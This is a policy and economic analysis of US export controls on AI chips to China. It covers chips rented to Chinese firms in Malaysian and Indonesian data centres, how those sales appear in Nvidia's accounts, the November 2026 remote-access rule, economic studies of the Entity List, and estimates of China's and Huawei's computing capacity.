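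The four estimates of around a million draw on many of the same press reports and on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The best physical evidence is Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres. ChinaTalk calculates from that data that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, with tenants who are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. About 94% of the tracked overseas capacity with such tenants is in three Johor data centres, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge. If TikTok does run mostly ordinary processors at DayOne, the 700,000 figure is too high.

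### Where the sales appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia records a sale under the country where its direct customer has its head office, and a tenant is never its direct customer.

| Arrangement | Nvidia's direct customer | Country in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys network switches for its own site in Malaysia | The Chinese company | China |
| A Malaysian operator buys servers from a Taiwanese builder and rents them to ByteDance | The Taiwanese builder | Taiwan |
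| Oracle buys chips itself for Batam and rents them to a Chinese company | Oracle | United States |
| Megaspeed buys chips from Nvidia and runs them for Alibaba | Megaspeed | Other |

A table by place of delivery would show no sales to China in any of these rows. A table by end customer would not attribute the rented chips to China either, because the end customer is the operator. Information about who rents the chips is in the operators' contracts, so BIS now requires suppliers to ask for it.

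Even in Megaspeed's case, Nvidia must have counted most of the purchases under another heading. It assigned $4.4 billion of revenue in fiscal 2025 and, by subtraction, $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026 to customers from outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Megaspeed could not plausibly have accounted for $7.5 billion of that total, so it probably bought most of its chips from server builders.

The hidden demand in Johor and Batam was worth roughly $11 billion to Nvidia. A B200 costs about $40,000 and Epoch AI counts it as about 2.5 H100s, so the 700,000 H100-equivalents added there cost about $16,000 each. By comparison, licensed Hopper chips for China brought in at most $3.3 billion in the six months to late October 2026.

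Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to 25 October 2026 was $293.6 billion. Customers with Chinese head offices probably accounted for around $22 billion, or 7.5%, using the earlier estimate for the October quarter. Adding the $11 billion for rented chips raises the share to about 11%. This estimate leaves out sites in Japan, Europe and the United States, as well as smuggled chips, and it counts all of each included site as Chinese. Renting therefore probably made Chinese demand about 50% larger than the accounts suggest, while almost none of Nvidia's AI chips went lawfully to China.

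### The November 2026 rule as a test

The remote-access rule immediately put much of this hidden demand at risk. Jefferies forecast $44 billion to $62 billion in lost data-centre revenue, the largest published estimate of the loss. The forecast was reported second-hand in the press.

Jefferies' estimate looks high beside the others. The Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, which would be worth about $29 billion at $16,000 each. Jefferies may have counted more than Chinese tenants, since the rule also affects chips for an operator's other customers and most non-American buyers in the five listed countries.

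Kress had already replied that demand elsewhere would make up for the loss. On 1 December, according to UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*, she said that some large cloud companies had planned capacity for Chinese customers, but that most had told Nvidia they could give it to others. Nvidia had taken the rule into account when it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. She added that smaller cloud companies abroad are a very limited part of its business.

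If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, this year's revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring next year's to about $740 billion. The lost sales Jefferies estimated would be 6% to 8% of that. Both claims can be true, since Jefferies estimated lost sales to one group of customers and Kress was describing the total. Kress has a strong incentive to reassure investors, and Nvidia has not yet reported a quarter under the rule, but a loss as large as Jefferies estimated is hard to reconcile with a raised forecast. Other buyers can make up for lost orders only while chips are scarce.

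Nvidia had started to limit its exposure before BIS released the rule. On 7 November, nine days before the release, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia was ordering foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* describes the 51% as a share of services, and adds that partners must join Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to keep their official status. In effect, Nvidia would no longer supply a company that rents most of its chips to Chinese customers.

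Nvidia's 51% condition fits BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is not enough to comply with the new rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition, but that would be more than six times BIS's limit.

Trade with the region seems to have slowed sharply since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, cites a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four listed South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. If those chips sell easily, that would support Kress's claim.

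### Malaysia's reaction and Beijing's

Malaysia has the most to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). Its government still supports complying with American rules. The investment minister, Johari Ghani, told operators that those unwilling to follow them "should not operate in Malaysia", and the ministry had operators warned against serving Megaspeed and the other blacklisted companies. The Vanguard USA reports that operators will also have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use.

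Lenders and investors have reacted faster than builders. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus have suspended plans to list their shares, and a banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his bank had paused new deals. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". Lee Ting Han, a member of Johor's state government, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations, though he did not know how much of Johor's capacity went to companies that the rule covers.

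Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank also expect a limited effect, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The construction firms they follow work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia. The forecasts differ largely because they concern different customers, and a data centre meant for ByteDance may stand empty while one for Microsoft goes ahead.

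China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures", The Vanguard USA reports, but by 4 December Beijing had not announced specific ones. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Beijing has carried out such threats before. When BIS blacklisted majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms makers need. The 2025 episode gives Beijing some reason to think it can bargain the new rule away.

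### Control of the chips against use of them

Opponents of restricting rentals argued that chips rented to Chinese firms stay under foreign control. Washington could cut off access if Chinese AI became more dangerous, and American cloud companies could meanwhile monitor some of their customers' activity. Tan adds that Washington can cut off access only once, and that doing so early would push China to make its own chips sooner. He also doubts that any single customer is a great danger, since INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could adjust a leading model but not train a new one. Supporters of the new rule replied that renting gives the same computing power as owning, so it makes little sense to ban sales but allow rentals.

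The evidence on computing power favours the rule's supporters. A model trained in Johor is no worse than one trained on the same chips in Shanghai, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their newest models in Johor. Tan's point about scale holds for INF Tech but not for Tencent, whose cancelled Oracle lease would have covered 100,000 chips.

Foreign owners also have real control over the chips they lease to Chinese firms. Oracle dropped that lease in early November after American officials raised concerns, before any rule required it to, whereas a smuggled chip would have kept working for years. Control is weaker when an intermediary holds the chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025, but Megaspeed kept the chips it had. Ending a lease also doesn't take back the models that the tenant has already trained.

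Washington had this power for about three years without using it, so during that time renting served Chinese developers about as well as buying would have. How much the two differ from now on depends on how much access the rule actually blocks. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule blocks sets China's advanced computing back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require blocking somewhat more than half of it.

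Several gaps in the rule could keep the figure below that. The exemption for recommender systems might cover much of ByteDance's capacity, and the policy analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could make it a large loophole. Chinese companies can still rent in the United States. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research expects middlemen to try Japan or Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The rule also covers data centres there, but a middleman could hide the tenant's identity.

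BIS will also decide how strictly to apply the rule. In guidance on 1 December, it said it would judge each operator's request to continue case by case, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. It has published no criteria for those decisions.

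## Statistical studies of firms hit by the controls

Company accounts and customs data record what happened after each rule. To measure a rule's effect, economists also need to know what would have happened without it, which they estimate from firms the rule did not touch. Most of their studies concern the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies, because it goes back to 1997 and provides hundreds of dated cases. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company almost anything that American export law covers, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse applications.

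### Event studies and difference-in-differences

An event study measures how investors react to an announcement. The researcher uses data from well before the announcement to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then subtracts the predicted movement from the actual one. If the market falls 1% on the day and the company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much, the prediction is −1.2%. An actual fall of 4% leaves an "abnormal return" of −2.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days or weeks gives the estimated effect.

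Difference-in-differences works on revenue, jobs or research spending over several years. It takes the change at affected firms and subtracts the change at similar unaffected firms:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose BIS blacklists a Chinese phone maker. Average revenue at its American suppliers rises from $100 million before the listing to $110 million after it, while average revenue at similar firms without a listed customer rises from $100 million to $118 million. The estimated effect of the listing is $10 million − $18 million = −$8 million, even though the suppliers' revenue rose.

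The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the rule. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years, but they cannot test the assumption for the years after the rule took effect.

### American suppliers that lost a Chinese customer

The standard study of the cost to American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It matches every Chinese entity that BIS had put on the Entity List and two smaller lists with a database of supplier relationships. The event study covers 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. The analysis of company accounts compares 126 affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a listing.

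| Outcome at affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price over 20 trading days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit relative to assets | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Investment in plant and equipment | No significant change |
| Number of customers | About −13% |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all suppliers together about $130 billion. Results varied widely, and in a quarter of the listings the supplier's shares did at least 2.3% better than predicted.

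Compared with similar firms, suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They won fewer new Chinese customers too. The paper's text gives that decline as 60% to 68%, but the coefficients in its table work out to 38% to 41%. The larger figures result from leaving out a minus sign.

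New customers did not fill the gap. In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and the share of their customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Australia did not rise. *Collateral Damage*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests this may be because buyers in third countries avoid American suppliers whose products could be restricted later.

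The revenue estimate deserves some caution. An 8.6% drop is large given that, on average, only 9.4% of these firms' customers were Chinese, though a buyer such as Huawei spends more than most. The researchers also left 17 cases out of the analysis of firms' accounts because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This favours cases in which the listing did real damage, though they report similar but noisier results with the 17 cases included.

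Other American data show a similar pattern. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), studies the 2014 restriction of exports to Russia. Affected firms also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

Neither study covers the AI chip rules. When one customer is put on the Entity List, its supplier can still sell the same product to others. The October 2022 rule cut off every customer in China at once from a product that was in short supply worldwide.

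### The trade in chips and chipmaking machines

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by economists at the European Commission's research centre, examines four rounds of American rules on chips, from June 2020 to November 2023. It compares exports of restricted products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations, using monthly data from seven economies for 32 customs codes between January 2017 and August 2024.

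One study estimates that the rules cut American chip exports to China by 21%. The estimate is imprecise. A version that also covers Russia and the arms-embargoed countries gives nearly the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 39% fall to no fall. The study calculates that a tax of roughly 4% to 7% on these exports would have had the same effect, which is a very low rate for rules that banned the best chips outright. Much of the reason is that the customs codes mix restricted chips with ordinary ones and few of Nvidia's AI chips ship from the United States.

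The larger effect was on chipmaking equipment. Exports of it to China from the other economies rose 66% relative to the comparison group, about $11.5 billion a year more than before. Exports from the European Union rose 139% and those from Japan 65%. The increase appeared about eight months after a rule and lasted. American equipment exports did not change significantly.

The toolmakers' accounts alone could not distinguish buying ahead of the rules from ordinary factory growth. Bonnet and colleagues compare restricted equipment with other products sent to China in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that raised Chinese imports in general. The comparison does not remove the effect of a Chinese subsidy aimed at chip factories. A country's exports can also include sales by foreign firms. Applied Materials, an American company, builds machines in Singapore, so it may account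 for part of Singapore's increase.

### Listed companies in China

When BIS lists Chinese companies, they lose American suppliers and find others at home. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that listed companies formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar companies did. The listed companies' total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose by 14% to 17% at allied-country suppliers that already sold to the listed companies.

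The accounts of companies listed under the controls suggest that when they replaced suppliers, many of the replacement products were worse or more expensive. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study by researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, finds that listing cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, and that most of these effects lasted. On average, listed companies did not fail, as listing did not significantly change their solvency ratio, a measure of a firm's ability to survive its debts.

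The 58% comes from 149 companies with usable accounts, out of 1,227 Chinese names on the list. Albertson and colleagues also note that they cannot see whether a listed company set up new firms to work around the restrictions. If a company moved its contracts to an unlisted sister firm, its own revenue would fall even if the group's did not, so the true loss to the group may be a good deal smaller.

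Studies of research and patents disagree about the direction of the effect:

| Study | Chinese firms affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List firms with shares traded in mainland China, 2017–2022 | Research spending and patent applications up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List firms | Fewer patents, and of lower quality |

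*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the cleanest comparison. In 2006 BIS proposed to control 77 categories of goods that China's armed forces might use, then dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% of their earlier average from the United States and by 55% from the whole world, so other countries did not make up the loss. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the same technologies.

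Even here the groups differed. BIS dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the military, so the Chinese state had more reason to fund research on the goods that stayed on the list. The goods controlled in 2007 were also far easier to make than an H100.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that the increase in innovation after listing was concentrated in firms facing stronger competition and higher costs. Several other recent papers reviewed by Albertson and colleagues also report more innovation after listing. Some measure it as research intensity, the share of revenue a firm spends on research, which can be misleading. If listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58% and its research spending stays the same, its research intensity rises 2.4-fold.

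In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) counted patents and used citations to judge their quality. They found that firms suffered less if they already had many patents or worked in fields where China was close to the American frontier. American firms with Chinese research partners also produced fewer patents in the restricted fields. Application counts are the weaker measure because Chinese local governments long paid firms to file, but citations take years to build up, which puts recent patents at a disadvantage. Together, the studies make it likely that listed firms try harder to invent substitutes, but they don't establish whether the substitutes are any good.

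Technology also flows into China through foreign firms' patents, which publish how an invention works. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields, while applications from other foreign countries did not fall significantly.

### The argument about lost research

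The chip industry's main economic objection to the controls is that they reduce the money available for research. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm sells one million or two million of them, so a firm with a larger market can afford more design work. *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that if American firms lose the Chinese market, they will earn less and spend less on the next generation of chips, while the rivals who take over the sales can spend more.

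ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models American firms losing all, half, a quarter or a tenth of their chip sales in China. It starts from trade association figures for 2024, when these firms sold about $77 billion of chips there and spent 17.7% of their revenue on research.

| Scenario | Sales lost in the first year ($ billion) | Research lost in the first year ($ billion) | Research lost in the fifth year ($ billion) |
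|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 76.7 | About 14 | 15.3 |
| Half of Chinese sales lost | 38.4 | About 7 | 7.6 |
| A quarter lost | 19.2 | About 3 | 3.8 |
| A tenth lost (Entity List) | 7.7 | About 1 | 1.5 |

In the first scenario, American firms hold 38% of the world chip market after five years, compared with 48% without decoupling. ITIF presents full decoupling as hypothetical.

The research column is the sales column multiplied by 17.7%. The model therefore assumes the disputed claim that every dollar of sales lost in China cuts research spending by about 18 cents. It also assumes that American firms find no other buyers, and that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign firms from taking over the lost sales. BIS has used that rule for AI chips since 2022.

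ITIF's estimate of who gains the lost sales is less reliable than its estimate of the total. ITIF assigns Chinese firms only $9.1 billion of the lost $76.7 billion, and South Korean firms $20.6 billion, because it assumes that American firms hold the same share of the Chinese market for every kind of chip. That assumption implies $20.1 billion of American memory sales in China, but Micron, the largest American memory maker, earned only about $3 billion from mainland Chinese companies in the year to August 2024. With a more realistic mix, more of the lost sales would be in logic chips, where ITIF assigns Chinese firms a larger share.

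### Nvidia's research budget

The AI chip rules hit Nvidia most directly, so its research spending is an obvious test of their effects. The figures are from its annual reports. Its fiscal 2022 ended seven months before the first restrictions.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Research and development ($ billion) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 20% |
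| 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 10% |

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in three years, but not as a fixed share of revenue. It grew fastest in percentage terms in fiscal 2025 and in fiscal 2023, a year when revenue was flat. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, annual revenue rose by $103.5 billion and annual research spending rose by $5.6 billion, or about 5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

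Had Nvidia's Chinese sales grown as fast as its other sales in fiscal 2026, they would have been $26.9 billion higher. As a rough estimate, the controls may have reduced Nvidia's research spending by $4.8 billion at ITIF's rate of 17.7% of lost sales, or by about $1.5 billion at 5.4 cents per dollar. Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because Nvidia was not short of money for research. In fiscal 2025 it spent about $34 billion buying back its own shares, more than two and a half times its research budget.

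Andreas Schumacher used investor calls to sort the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index by whether the October 2022 rules had affected them. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports that affected firms spent 68% more on research in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, while the other firms spent 27% more. Both groups had raised research spending by about 30% after BIS listed Huawei in 2019.

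These numbers refute the claim that the controls have already shrunk American chip research, but research might have been larger without the controls. Nvidia is also the easiest case for defenders of the rules, since losing China would hurt a firm with flat sales elsewhere far more. The sample is biased too, because Schumacher used the index's membership in September 2024, and firms that had done badly since 2022 were less likely to be in it.

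In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, concedes that controls reduce American firms' sales. It argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the real danger is foreign firms selling China what American firms may not. On that view, the rise in European and Japanese equipment exports is more worrying than any fall in Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

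### Why the AI chip rules resist these methods

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rule. Demand for AI chips rose sharply, and the firms that sold them were the ones BIS had just restricted. Difference-in-differences cannot separate two shocks that hit the same firms at the same time. Applied literally to Schumacher's figures, it gives an effect of 68 − 27 = +41 percentage points, which would imply that export controls caused a surge in research. Schumacher's first explanation for the surge is the AI boom.

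Nvidia has no close match to serve as a comparison group. AMD sells the most similar products but came under the same export controls. Intel and Broadcom grew far more slowly, and no weighted mix of chip firms comes close to Nvidia's almost fivefold revenue growth in two years. Comparing Nvidia with these firms would mostly measure how well its products suited the AI boom.

An event study avoids part of this problem because it covers only days or weeks. It works better for the government's August 2022 letter to Nvidia or the April 2025 H20 letter than for a rule the press had discussed for months, because investors will have priced in part of such a rule's effect beforehand. However, it measures the losses investors expected, and in autumn 2022 they did not foresee the boom.

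Comparing products instead of firms, as Liu and colleagues did for 2007, has a different problem. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fall just under BIS's thresholds, so their sales are themselves a result of the rules. That makes them a poor comparison for chips just over the thresholds, although they would otherwise be the natural one.

No Chinese companies can serve as an unaffected comparison group, because the chip rules have applied to every buyer in China since October 2022, whether or not BIS has listed it. A study that compares listed with unlisted companies therefore measures the additional harm of being listed, but not the loss of Nvidia's best chips, which both groups share.

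## Estimates of China's computing stock and home-made chips

Revenue is a poor measure of a country's AI computing power because chips at the same price differ widely in computing power. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, but the total computing power of the AI chips it legally sold them hardly grew. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s between the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, together equal in computing power to about 155,000 H100s. The H20s that Nvidia sold before February 2025 were equal to about 164,000 H100s.

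### From dollars to H100-equivalents

To turn a revenue figure into computing power, an analyst removes whatever did not pay for AI chips, divides the rest by the price of a chip and multiplies by the chip's performance relative to an H100:

H100-equivalents = R × s ÷ p × k

Here R is revenue, s is the share of revenue from AI chips rather than networking or other server parts, p is the price of one chip, and k is the chip's computing power divided by the H100's.

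Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026. Malay Mail's *Sources* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the price that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers for an H200 as about $27,000, and the price of an eight-chip module as about 1.5 million yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, the module works out at $26,800 per chip, so the two prices agree. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so k is 1. Nvidia has not disclosed the mix of products, and the result depends on it:

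| Assumption | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All H200s at $25,000 | $2.4 billion ÷ 25,000 | 96,000 |
| All H200s at $27,000 | $2.4 billion ÷ 27,000 | 89,000 |
| H200s at $27,000, with 16% of revenue from networking | $2.4 billion × 0.84 ÷ 27,000 | 75,000 |
| A quarter of revenue from H20s at $12,000, the rest from H200s at $27,000 | 50,000 × 0.15 + 66,700 | 74,000 |
| All H20s at $12,000 | 200,000 × 0.15 | 30,000 |

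The 16% is networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue a year earlier, from Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. It is probably too high here, because Nvidia's figure covers licensed products and much of its networking equipment seems to need no licence. The sales are also unlikely to have been all H20s, since Chinese companies had hardly used their H20 licences. A reasonable range is 70,000 to 96,000 H100-equivalents.

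That is 1.2% to 1.7% of the computing power Nvidia ships in an average quarter of 2026, if Epoch AI is right that the year's total will be about 23 million H100-equivalents. The same sales made up 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Chinese customers got less computing power for their money because the H200 is an old chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years while their prices doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years. Customers who can buy only older models miss most of that gain.

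Leaving out s produces large errors. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese companies was $7,880 million, enough to buy 292,000 H200s. But its Hopper shipments to China were worth less than $890 million, enough for at most 33,000.

In smuggling cases, it is also hard to convert the dollar value of servers into a number of chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026) reports that a server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026 and about $1 million in China. A billion dollars of B300 hardware is 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for a bare chip, about 14,500 at the American server price, and 8,000 at the Chinese one.

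### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI has the most detailed public count of who owns the world's AI chips. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports, and divides them among owners using capital spending, company disclosures and its own tracking of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google. It also estimated that China's share had fallen over time, while the share owned by the five largest American data-centre companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

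The 5% excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and the products of every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. Each omission can be compared with the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table adds ChinaTalk's count of the smaller Chinese chipmakers, Epoch AI's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's median for renting.

| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents (million) | Share of world total |
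|---|---|---|
| Legally bought American chips and Huawei's chips | 1.0 | 5% |
| Also chips from other Chinese makers | 1.2 | 6% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.9 | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.9 | 14% |

The last figure would be about 10% using the low ends of the ranges for smuggling and renting, and about 23% using the high ends. Both extremes are unlikely because they require the two estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

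ChinaTalk's total, from a similar count, is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino, another writer at the newsletter, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until both had finished, so their agreement is some evidence for the total, though Corvino warns that they may have made errors that cancel out.

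Chinese officials put the country's AI computing power at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*. That is 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, or 1.05 million H100-equivalents. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article quotes a government speech that gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, which would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the officials counted 16-bit operations. That last estimate falls between the table's totals with and without smuggled chips, so the Chinese and American estimates are at least similar in scale.

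For late 2026, the Institute for Progress's estimate of rented chips implies that China has about 4.2 million H100-equivalents in all, and ChinaTalk's implies around 6 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million. China's share would then be at most 10% by the first estimate and 14% by the second. China's computing power has probably grown by half or more in a year without its share rising.

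People still cite figures of 15% for China and about 70% for the United States, which Tao attributes to Epoch AI. These are close to the results of a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers.

### Counting Huawei's chips

About half of the AI computing power inside China comes from Chinese chips, and Huawei designed most of them. Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, calls its AI chips Ascend, and the foundry SMIC makes a growing share of their processors. Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei produces have differed by a factor of four:

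| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, middle assumption | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high assumption | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, shipments in the first half only | Over 300,000 | 572,000 |

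The 2025 estimates from officials, SemiAnalysis and people close to Huawei come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire also included a deliberately high case of 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI later settled on the same number. The Commerce Department's figure was too low by any later count, because Huawei shipped more than 200,000 chips in the first half of 2025 alone.

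The officials may have meant chips that China could make without foreign parts. Huawei's 2025 output depended heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, before BIS tightened the rules for foundries in January 2025. McGuire estimates that Huawei got nearly 3 million processor dies this way. Dies are the pieces of silicon that go into a chip.

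IDC and Epoch AI worked separately, and their numbers fit together well. IDC's first-half count is 38% of Epoch AI's full-year estimate for 2026 and at least 38% for 2025. According to Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", machines that join many chips into one system, to over 370 customers (The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). Wang did not give the number of chips. If each supernode had 384, as in Huawei's best-known model, the total would be more than 384,000.

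Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the ratio at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

### The memory limit

HBM limits Huawei's output more than processors do. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's most advanced factories could process about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 processor dies, and each chip needs two. If half of the dies work, SMIC gets 35 chips from a wafer, and making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of its advanced capacity. If only a quarter work, it would take 12%.

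Each chip also needs memory, and until 2026 Chinese firms relied on stock they had bought abroad. Epoch AI reconstructs what is left:

1. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which makes about 166 million gigabytes.
2. Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each in late 2024 and 2025. Assuming that a fifth of the packages failed, these used about 122 million gigabytes.
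3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, again allowing for failures.

Including memory that Epoch AI thinks Huawei smuggled in during 2025 raises the number to 430,000. Epoch AI calls this part speculative because it inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

The table gives Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 by source of memory. The last column applies its performance figures to each chip.

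| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of Huawei's computing power this year depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing the user's input, the part of running a model that needs the least memory speed.

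From 2027 Huawei's output will depend mostly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing power, its output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output in computing power.

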